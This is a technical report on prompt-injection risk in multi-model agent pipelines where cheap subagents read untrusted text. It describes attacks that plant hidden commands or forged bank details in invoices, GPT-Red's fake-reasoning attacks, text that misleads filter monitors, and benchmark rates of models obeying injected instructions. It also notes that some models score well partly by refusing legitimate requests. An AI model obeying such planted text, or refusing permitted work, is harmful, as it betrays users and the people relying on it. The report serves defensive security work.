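# Cheap subagents as the weakest link in multi-model agent pipelines

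## Strong orchestrators, cheap subagents and untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks. Many agents now use a strong, expensive model to plan the task and make decisions, and cheaper models to do the parts that look routine. Much of that routine work is reading web pages, emails, source code and PDFs, and strangers write a lot of this material. An attacker who adds a few sentences to it can get them read by the cheapest model in the system, which reports to the model that can send emails or make payments.

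*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a minimal version of a tool call. The developer tells the model to write a line such as `action:search_email(search terms)` whenever it needs to search the user's mail. Ordinary software scans the model's output for that pattern, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. Newer systems use more elaborate formats, but the model still makes its request in text, and software still acts on it and returns the result as text.

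An orchestrator is the model that plans a task, hands parts of it to other models and acts on what they return. A subagent is a separate model instance that carries out one of those parts, with its own tools and its own context (the text it receives as input). The orchestrator usually delegates through tool calls. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, lists five tools for this in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which spawn a subagent, send it input, resume it, wait for it and close it. The orchestrator decides when to use them and what task to assign.

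### One delegation, step by step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient case because Anthropic documents each stage. The orchestrator first writes a brief, a message that describes the task. The subagent starts from that brief in a fresh context. It has its own standing instructions and usually the project's instruction files, but it sees none of the conversation so far and none of the files that the orchestrator has already read. (One variety, the fork, does inherit the whole conversation.)

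The subagent also inherits most of the orchestrator's tools unless its definition restricts them. Explore, the built-in subagent for searching code, lacks the tools for writing and editing files. The subagent works alone, perhaps through dozens of searches and pages, and then returns a report. The orchestrator receives only this report, without the pages, the dead ends or the intermediate reasoning.

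OpenAI gives developers a small example of the same cycle. Two subagents each read the release notes for one version of a product and extract the changes customers will notice and any steps customers must take to migrate. The main agent waits for both, then merges their findings into one summary.

Subagents can save time by working in parallel, but Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that their main value lies in what they keep out of the orchestrator's context. During a refactoring job with four subagents, Garg's orchestrator suggested checking on their progress. The check pulled one agent's complete raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the main conversation, where it remained for every later turn. Garg notes that this is one engineer's experience of a few sessions, but both Anthropic and OpenAI give the same reason for using subagents.

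The isolation has a security drawback. An odd date or a missing reference number in a document stays in the subagent's context unless the subagent reports it, so the strongest model in the system may never see a detail it would have flagged as suspicious.

### Why the reader tends to be cheap

A reader is a subagent that opens untrusted content and reports on it. Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered, such as a supplier's invoice, a web page or a comment in a code repository. A same-tier reader is the same model as the orchestrator or an equally strong one. The main reason to use a lower-tier model instead is its lower list price.

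Model companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation 25,000 and a research paper in PDF 125,000. A million tokens of input cost $8 on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and ten cents on GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI sells for high-volume work. Anthropic's prices have a similar spread. Its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million tokens of input, and *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newer Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The last column below gives the price of feeding each model 200 average web pages, or 500,000 tokens, in batches small enough for the lowest rate.

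| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Reading 200 web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.05 |

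So Astra costs eighty times as much as Luna, and Opus 5.5 forty times as much as Haiku 5.5. Real savings will be smaller than these ratios suggest, partly because a stronger model may need fewer tokens for the same job. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* estimates that GPT-6 Astra costs less per task than earlier models, despite its higher price per token. Delegation also adds work, because every subagent has to read the context it needs before it can start. Still, these effects seem unlikely to cancel a factor of forty very often.

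A cheap model can match an expensive one at reading honest documents and still do much worse on hostile ones. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure facts by searching, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% at a total cost of $33.27. About three months later, the small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33. OpenAI therefore suggests that a legal-technology company use its smaller models to extract the text of handwritten memos before a more capable agent analyses them. But BrowseComp measures how well a model finds information, and nobody plants text there to mislead it.

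According to their current documentation, Claude Code and Codex do not generally give reading tasks to a cheaper model by default, although Wang and Mannby (2026), who attacked both products in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, describe the cheaper subagent as the one that each spawns by default. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs on the orchestrator's model unless someone chooses another. The Explore subagent used to run on Haiku in every session, but according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it has inherited the orchestrator's model since version 2.1.198. The exception is when the orchestrator is a Fable model, Anthropic's most expensive tier, in which case Explore usually runs one tier lower, on Opus. Codex subagents now also inherit the orchestrator's model by default. According to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Subagents* manual, Codex chose the model when the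 user had not, and was likely to pick the small GPT-5.4 mini for fast scans.

Both companies nevertheless encourage people to use cheap models as readers. Anthropic lists lower cost, through models like Haiku, among the main reasons to use subagents. For Codex, OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper relative of its then flagship, for exploration, read-heavy scans and reviewing large files. It recommends the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for clear, repeatable jobs, and one of its sample configurations uses Luna to read documentation. Wang and Mannby's pairings, Opus 5 with Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with Terra, are thus close to what a cost-conscious user would set up after reading the manuals.

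A cheap reader can also appear without anyone configuring it. The orchestrator in Claude Code can choose a model each time it starts a subagent, and its choice normally overrides the subagent's own setting. A subagent that starts further subagents passes its model down by default, so one reviewer on Haiku can create a whole branch of subagents on Haiku. Some users ask the orchestrator to choose. In July 2026 Willison (2026) told Claude Code to use its judgement and run coding tasks on a suitable lower-power model, to stretch an allowance of the expensive one. Claude Code saved the request as a standing note for the project, which kept design, auditing and synthesis with the main model and assigned the rest to lower-power models.

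### Why a model can take data for a command

Unlike an accounting program, which only stores the text on an invoice, a language model can follow instructions in the text it processes, because it receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any web page a tool has fetched as one run of text. Developers mark which part came from where and train models to give the user's words more weight than a stranger's, but this learned tendency can fail on wording that the training did not cover. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains the sentence "delete all of my messages", the model has to infer from context that it should summarise the sentence rather than act on it.

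Filtering out text that looks like a tool call does not help much because, as Willison points out, the attacker does not need to write one. The model can turn a plain English request into a tool call itself. Developers also cannot simply forbid the model to follow instructions in files, because some files, such as the AGENTS.md project files that coding agents load, exist to instruct it. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in such files and advises developers to audit the files the model can access.

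An injected instruction is a command that an attacker hides in untrusted content to make a model act against its user. Researchers usually call this technique indirect prompt injection. It is the better known of two ways to attack a reader, and most published defences address it.

The other way is forged evidence, which is false information that an attacker plants in untrusted content. It gives no command and works because the model believes it. Wang and Mannby planted such records, for example a notice that an earlier entry had been amended. A model that acts on this notice is still following its instructions, but with false information. A filter that looks for commands will not catch the forgery, and better training in whose orders to follow does not address the problem, since there is no order to refuse. Checking whether the information is true would help, for example by comparing it with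 the original record. That check does little against a hidden command, which need not contain any false statement.

Both attacks exploit what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority tricked it. The attacker cannot send mail from the company's account or move its money, but the agent can, so the attacker gets the agent to do it. Splitting the agent into several models complicates this, because the model that reads the attacker's text may have almost no authority, while the model with the authority may never read that text.

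### The attacker and two invoices

From here on, this report assumes an attacker who can only write text that the reader will see. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the models or the software that connects them, and cannot read or alter the messages between agents. Anyone who can send an email, publish a web page or open an issue in a public code repository has this ability.

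Such a person can also try more than once, since someone who can send one invoice can usually send fifty. Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little without the number of attempts.

The running example is an invented office assistant. Every Friday a bookkeeper asks it to go through the week's supplier invoices and schedule the payments. The orchestrator is a strong model that can look up the client list, send email and schedule payments. It passes the invoices to a cheap subagent, the reader, whose only tool opens files. It asks the reader to report each supplier's name, the amount, the due date, the bank account and anything else relevant to payment. The reader returns a paragraph or two of free text.

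Attack A is an invoice with an injected instruction on its last page, in white type on a white background. It tells the assistant to forward the client list to an outside address before processing the invoice. A person would not see the instruction, but it is in the text that the reader receives. The reader has no email tool, so it cannot send the list even if it obeys. The attack works only if the reader passes the demand along, perhaps as a harmless-sounding condition of payment. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that files and web pages read by a subagent may contain instructions aimed at the main conversation, and that these can appear in the subagent's report.

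Attack B uses forged evidence. The attacker sends a notice on a real supplier's letterhead, claiming that the supplier's bank account has changed and giving the details of the attacker's own account. The notice contains no command to the assistant. The genuine record, with the old account number, is still in the company's files. This fraud is much older than AI agents, and a careful accounts clerk deals with it by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The reader in the example can't make calls and hasn't been told to compare records. If it reports the new account as a fact, the orchestrator will schedule the payment as the bookkeeper asked.

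Attacks like these succeed if the text fools the reader, the error reaches an agent that can act, and the system allows the harmful act. The reader is fooled in attack A if it treats the hidden line as part of its job, and in attack B if it believes the notice. The reader can't send mail or pay anyone, so whether the error reaches an agent that can depends on how much of the attacker's text ends up in the report and how the orchestrator treats it. A rule that blocks client data from leaving by email would stop attack A even if the models were fooled. Attack B is harder to stop with a rule because the bookkeeper does want to pay this supplier, and only the account number is wrong.

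## How often cheaper models obey injected instructions

In one large benchmark, attackers succeeded against the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models more than twice as often as against the flagship. But OpenAI's own test ranked the same three models in the opposite order. Both results can be right, because the two tests count different things and use different attackers.

### What the tests count

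Developers test resistance to injected instructions by giving the model a legitimate task, a set of tools and some content in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. In a test based on attack A, the task would be to process the week's invoices, and the attack would succeed if the model emailed out the client list. The model would count as resisting the attack if it ignored the hidden instruction and finished the invoices, but also if it tried to send the list and failed. Such a test would not cover attack B, which gives no instruction.

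The simplest approach is to test every new model on the same set of known attacks, but the set stops being useful once all the models resist nearly every attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August versions of the models in ChatGPT, gives scores of 0.998 to 1.000 out of 1 on known attacks that arrive through connectors (links to outside services such as a mailbox). These scores are too close together to separate a cheap model from an expensive one. OpenAI had retired the test by September, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

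An adaptive attacker revises its attack after seeing how a model responds. Anthropic used one called Shade, made by the security firm Gray Swan, in tests for the Claude Opus 5 system card, the safety report released with the model in July 2026. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic notes that most real attackers get fewer, because they don't know the details of the target system and each attempt raises the chance of detection. In the coding tests, though, Shade had practised on earlier models, which may make newer models look more resistant than they are.

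Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers, falls somewhere between these approaches. Competition participants looked for attacks on frontier models in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use (operating a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard) and other tool use. Every attack aimed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. The version in the Opus 5 system card keeps 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on many different models. The attacks are fixed, but people developed them against live models, and they are much harder to resist than an average malicious email.

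### One attempt or fifteen

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969^15), but Anthropic reports 20.0%. The gap is smaller for Claude Opus 4.8, whose single-attempt rate of 0.5% implies about 7% at fifteen attempts, compared with a reported 5.5%. The gap can be much larger with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, on which 4.7% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The same formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred,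 but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

This is probably because successes cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. Shade made 2,800 attempts, 200 at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of them (0.54%) worked. All 15 successes came from a single scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the formula would predict at least one success in about two thirds of them.

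A model's single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios where it resists injections well and scenarios where it resists them poorly. Extra attempts achieve little where the model is strong, and where it is weak, one of the first few attempts has often worked already. Putting the average into the formula therefore overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed.

If the bookkeeper's Friday invoices resemble the one scenario where attacks succeeded, an attacker who sends fifty would have a 98% chance of at least one success. If they resemble a scenario where no attack succeeded, all fifty could fail. The average doesn't show which case applies. The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts. An attacker who does may make the fiftieth invoice much more convincing than the first, so the real chance of success could be higher than the formula gives.

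### Two tests with opposite rankings

The GPT-5.6 models make a good test case because they have a clear price order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists Sol as the most expensive, Terra in the middle and Luna as the cheapest. The table below shows their results on the Gray Swan benchmark, as Anthropic reports them, and on OpenAI's own test, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports them. Lower is better in both columns.

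| Model | Gray Swan: at least one success in 15 attempts | OpenAI's test: average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

One difference between the columns is what they count, and this alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model obeys injected instructions in 2.94% of attempts in every scenario. An attacker who makes fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once 36% of the time. A second model obeys more often on average, in 3.77% of attempts, but only in a twentieth of the scenarios. Fifteen attempts would succeed against it in at most 5% of scenarios, so it is much safer against a persistent attacker despite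 its higher average.

That probably isn't the whole explanation, however. If attempts within a scenario are independent, clustering can only make the fifteen-attempt figure lower than the formula predicts. For Luna's figure to reach 43.9%, at least 3.8% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark must have succeeded against it, compared with 3.1% for Sol. So Luna seems to do worse than Sol there even when both tests count in the same way.

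The two tests also differ in their attackers. OpenAI's test uses attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompts that make other models break their instructions. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its production models, so all three GPT-5.6 models may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks, and a small model could plausibly learn this about as well as a large one. The attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark came from people, who used different methods. If the larger model is better at applying what it learned to unfamiliar attacks, the gap between tiers would appear on Gray Swan's test and vanish on OpenAI's. This is an inference from how the tests work, and it isn't needed to explain OpenAI's results. Less than one percentage point separates Sol from Luna on that test, and the difference may be noise or reflect the mix of environments.

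The Gray Swan column seems the better guide for choosing a reader, since strangers on the internet are not GPT-Red and can try many times. Its main weakness is that Anthropic published it and its models did better. But the testing conditions did not favour Anthropic, because its models ran without additional safeguards while the others ran on their public services, which may include some. OpenAI has also published a Gray Swan result for Sol that is no more favourable, a rate of 27.0% within fifteen attempts on a larger set of 1,810 attacks.

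### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was much harder to fool. OpenAI reports that attacks in the larger Gray Swan set succeeded against it 8.5% of the time within fifteen attempts, less than a third of Sol's rate. On the company's own test, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The cheaper GPT-6 models followed in September, and OpenAI brought them to ChatGPT in October. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, gives the results from the October safety report. GPT-6 Sol failed to resist 2.87% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 4.20%, so this time the cheaper model failed about one and a half times as often on OpenAI's own test. Luna also did worse against direct attacks, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions, although both models failed very rarely there (0.01% for Sol and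 0.21% for Luna).

The two October figures are more useful compared with each other than with the GPT-5.6 figures, because the test conditions probably changed. If they hadn't, the rise in Luna's failure rate from 2.94% to 4.20% would mean that it had become easier to hijack, but OpenAI said in September that both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had improved substantially on their predecessors. When OpenAI tested the August models for ChatGPT, it ran all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, and it may have done the same in October.

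Results for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, a very cheap model released the same week, are more encouraging. Pogorelec reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting adaptive attackers, in both coding and computer use, but remained behind Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Pogorelec gives the benchmark ranking without the percentages, so the gap could be anything from trivial to serious.

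Most of the remaining weakness on the Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use, where the model works from what appears on a screen. The office assistant's reader subagent never does this because its only tool opens files. A company that used Haiku 5.5 to click through supplier websites would have more reason to worry than one that used it to read invoices as text.

### When a low rate only means the model is weak

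An injected instruction counts as a success only if the model accepts it and then carries it out. In attack A, carrying it out could mean finding the client list among other files, choosing the right tool and filling in the address correctly. A weak model may accept the instruction but fail at one of these steps.

A weak model can have a lower attack success rate than a strong one because it fails to complete most of the injected instructions it accepts. For example, a hypothetical strong model that accepts 4% of injected instructions and completes 95% of those has an attack success rate of 3.8%. A weak model that accepts 40% but completes only 5% of those has a rate of 2%, so it looks safer even though the strong model is better at recognising whose instructions to follow. This may partly explain why Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a low rate on the multi-agent benchmark MultiAgentDojo.

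In a system with several models, a reader's inability to carry out an attack offers little protection. The reader in attack A only has to copy the demand into its report, which even a very weak model can do, and the orchestrator is capable enough to carry it out. A test in which one model must both read the attack and carry it out can therefore make a weak reader look safer than it would be in practice.

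Caution can also inflate a model's score, because a model that refuses anything unusual will refuse some attacks along with a good deal of legitimate work. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores on jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help) may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The warning doesn't cover injected instructions, but the same problem could arise there, and the assistant would then decline to process some legitimate invoices.

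Neither explanation fits GPT-5.6 Luna very well. Within fifteen attempts, 43.9% of attackers succeed against it, so it can clearly carry out many attacks, and the Gray Swan scenarios are as difficult as real tasks for frontier models. If anything, its Gray Swan figure may understate how often it accepts an injected instruction.

### What price, size and developer predict

Within one company's range, cheaper models usually have a higher rate of successful attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark. The difference persists between models of comparable ability. According to OpenAI, Terra performs competitively with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. But Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Someone who replaced GPT-5.5 with Terra to read and summarize text might see no change in the quality of the summaries, even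 though a persistent attacker would be about one and a half times as likely to succeed.

The pattern is much less regular against adaptive attackers. The following rates from Anthropic are the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards. Shade carried out the coding and computer-use attacks, and professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) wrote the browser-use attacks.

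| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5, the cheapest of the four models, resisted injected instructions best in coding and browser use, though its lead in coding is too small to mean much. In browser use, attacks succeeded against it less than a third as often as against Opus 5, but in computer use they succeeded about four times as often. A cheap Claude model could therefore have been the safest choice for reading web pages and a poor one for operating a desktop.

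Size is an even worse guide. In the browser test, injections succeeded against Mythos 5 about thirty times as often as against the smaller Sonnet 5, and the blogger thezvi remarks in *Claude Opus 5* that most tasks don't need a model as big as Mythos anyway. Generation made more difference than size here. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of injections fell by about 90% in every column.

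How often a model obeys injected instructions also depends on its settings, so one number per model is not enough. Turning off reasoning raised Sonnet 5's rate in computer use from 2.25% to 6.04%, so a user who does this to save money may also reduce security. Without reasoning, Opus 4.8 obeyed less often in the browser (17.8% instead of 31.5%) but more often in coding (17.44% instead of 7.03%). Anthropic does not explain these mixed results, and it would be unwise to derive a general rule from them.

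A model's developer was the strongest predictor of how often attacks succeeded on the July benchmark. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded at most 5.9% of the time against every Claude model, compared with 16.5% against the best model from any other company. They succeeded against OpenAI's flagship more than three times as often as against Sonnet 5, a model from the middle of Anthropic's range. Astra has since closed part of that gap, and a single release could erase a lead of this kind. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's on the larger attack set, while Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller one, but the two sets are too different for a precise comparison.

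Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna now cost exactly the same, so the choice between them can't rest on price. Published rates of obeying injected instructions help only partly, because they mostly measure whether a model carries out an attack by itself. A more informative test for the office assistant would be to plant instructions in a few hundred sample invoices, run each candidate several times at the settings it will use in practice, and count how often the attacker's demand appears in the report.

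## Training and filters that make the reading model harder to fool

A company can make its reader safer without redesigning the rest of the system, either by choosing a model whose developer trained it to resist injected instructions or by putting a filter between the untrusted text and the reader. The office in the running example could add a filter itself, but OpenAI mostly controls how a model like GPT-6 Luna is trained.

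### Separating instructions from data

Database programmers faced a similar problem long before language models. If a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor could type a command of their own. The lasting fix was to send the command and the text separately, so the database could not confuse them. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tried to give language models the same separation.

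In StruQ, ordinary software takes the developer's instruction and the data as two inputs and joins them with reserved separator tokens. It deletes anything in the data that matches a separator, so an attacker can't fake the end of the data and start a new instruction. Chen and colleagues then took models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained them on a mix of ordinary tasks and tasks with an extra instruction planted in the data. The correct answer always followed the developer's instruction and ignored the planted one.

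Hand-written attacks on models trained with StruQ succeeded less than 2% of the time, but automated attacks succeeded more often. On a Llama model, StruQ cut the success rate of TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack, from 97% to 9%. It cut the success rate of GCG only from 97% to 58%. GCG uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text make the model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions, so an attacker can run it directly only on a model whose weights are available.

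*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separators and changes the training. Each example pairs an answer that follows the developer's instruction with one that obeys the injected instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often as against StruQ. However, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested both methods on more varied tasks, and GCG succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ and 72% against SecAlign on one benchmark. The separators reliably mark where the data begin, but the models were trained to ignore instructions there using only a narrow set of simple attacks.

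### An attacker that trains alongside the defender

OpenAI's answer was to train the attacker too. By December 2025 it was already using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to find attacks on its browser agent, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, applied the idea with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model. Each round of training works roughly like this:

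1. The training software picks a defending model, an ordinary task and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
2. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did and revises the text. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
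3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything that a real outsider could not change.
4. The software inserts the final text and lets the defender continue. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
5. Both models learn from the result.

The defender has to finish the task because otherwise it could win by refusing everything. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a few tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker, GPT-Red, against many defenders. GPT-Red discovered, among other techniques, how to write text that resembles the defender's private reasoning, which the defender then wrongly treats as its own plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the finished attacker beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 Gray Swan competition,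 compared with 13% for human attackers.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a test where the attacker writes as the user, GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2% of the fake-reasoning attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4%. For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and held out the stronger half for evaluation, along with some whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. Its resistance on this held-out material ranged from just over 50% to 89%. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

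The held-out results are probably the best guide to unfamiliar attacks, and they show a considerable risk of failure. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 competition dataset, apart from one that the graders had mismarked. But on the harder Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol 20% of the time within fifteen attempts. A perfect score on last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist persistent attackers with better ones.

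This kind of training seems to work on smaller models. In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues used a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender, and its resistance to direct injections improved almost steadily. It also became more robust than models trained against attackers that did not learn. But a small model without enough of this training is easy to attack. GPT-Red got a coding agent to leak data in several test scenarios. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, which Codex once tended to use for quick scans.

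This training does little against attack B, but an attack can combine a command with forged evidence. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Its message contained a command, but the command worked because fabricated metadata made the message look like it came from a trusted administrator.

### Filters that flag, remove or label text

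Filters work without changing the reading model. The simplest are classifiers, which predict whether a text contains a prompt injection. Several popular ones, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. If the classifier flags an invoice, the system can block it or send it to a person.

Other filters remove the injected text before the main model reads the rest of the document. *PISanitizer* (2025) calls this prompt sanitization. The system in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) scores how each sentence relates to the user's instruction, then removes extreme outliers and sentences that read like standalone commands, along with suspicious neighbours. In an invoice, this should catch a demand for the client list, but it might also remove a legitimate command such as "please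 pay within 30 days".

A general-purpose language model can also do the cleaning. *CausalArmor* (2026) prompts such a model to remove commands and hidden text and keep only factual data relevant to the user's request. A cleaner that follows this prompt would delete the hidden line in attack A but keep the new account number in attack B, because the number looks like factual data the bookkeeper needs.

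*SPILLWAY* (2026) is unusual in covering this fraud. It cleans text with fixed rules instead of a model, and one rule removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. That would stop attack B as described, but it would also remove honest notices. The rule probably wouldn't help against a forged invoice that prints the wrong account number without mentioning a change.

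Developers can also leave the text intact and label it. Spotlighting adds markers so the model can tell trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. GitHub Next's *Canary*, a description of a filter for coding agents, recommends labels as a baseline but warns against relying on them, because the model can ignore them.

### The filter reads the attacker's text too

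Most filters are themselves cheap models reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to fool them too. If a filter misses 10% of attacks, the reader follows 10% of the attacks it sees, and the two fail independently, only 1% of attacks succeed. But an attacker can look for a single text that fools both models, which could bring the true figure close to 10%.

*AgentWatcher* (2026) tested attacks aimed at the filter. Some addressed the monitoring model directly, for example by giving it a false definition of prompt injection too narrow to cover the attack, and such text could influence the verdict. However, *AttriGuard* (2026) found that its checking model was harder to hijack than the agent it protected, because the checking model had a shorter context and a specialised prompt. A filter model can therefore be safer than an equally cheap reader, since its job is much narrower.

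The filter's permitted output also matters, because a fooled classifier can only give the wrong verdict, while a fooled cleaning model writes text that the reading model then treats as clean. GitHub Next therefore limits its detectors to two verdicts, harmful or harmless, and gives them no tools. Three models from different companies vote, and a document passes only if at least two classify it as harmless. If the result is unclear, the system blocks the document.

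In a test on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs, the best cheap trio missed four harmful ones (1.4%), while Claude Opus 4.8 alone missed three (1.0%). Neither blocked anything harmless. The trio used about two thirds more tokens but cost less than half as much under GitHub's pricing at the time. An even cheaper trio also missed four harmful inputs, but it blocked three harmless ones, or about 1%. At that rate, an office that receives a hundred genuine invoices a week would have to release about one of them by hand. These results are promising for cheap filters, but only 95 of the harmful inputs were prompt injections, and nobody adapted the attacks to the detectors.

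### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked and kept the best for the next round. In some versions a language model suggested changes to earlier attempts, and in others the attacking model learned from its scores. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

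Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Applies SecAlign's approach to agents | 96% |
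| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a test model from a secret word | 100% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a harmless request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept each defence's original benchmark. Still, MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1%. Many successful attacks on the classifiers contained nothing obviously malicious. They presented the harmful step as company policy or as a step required to finish the user's task. A classifier that flagged every such sentence would block much ordinary business correspondence. Stacking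 several filters did not solve the problem either, although Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Unlike a fraudster with a fake invoice, these attackers had plenty of computing power and could see a classifier's confidence score when they attacked one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an adaptive attacker that is closer to the fraudster. This attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, learns only whether an attack succeeded and has few attempts, though it can use a strong language model to write them. When PIGuard protected an agent running on the older, cheap GPT-4o mini, it blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. Of the five defences that stopped all or nearly all the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against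 the adaptive ones.

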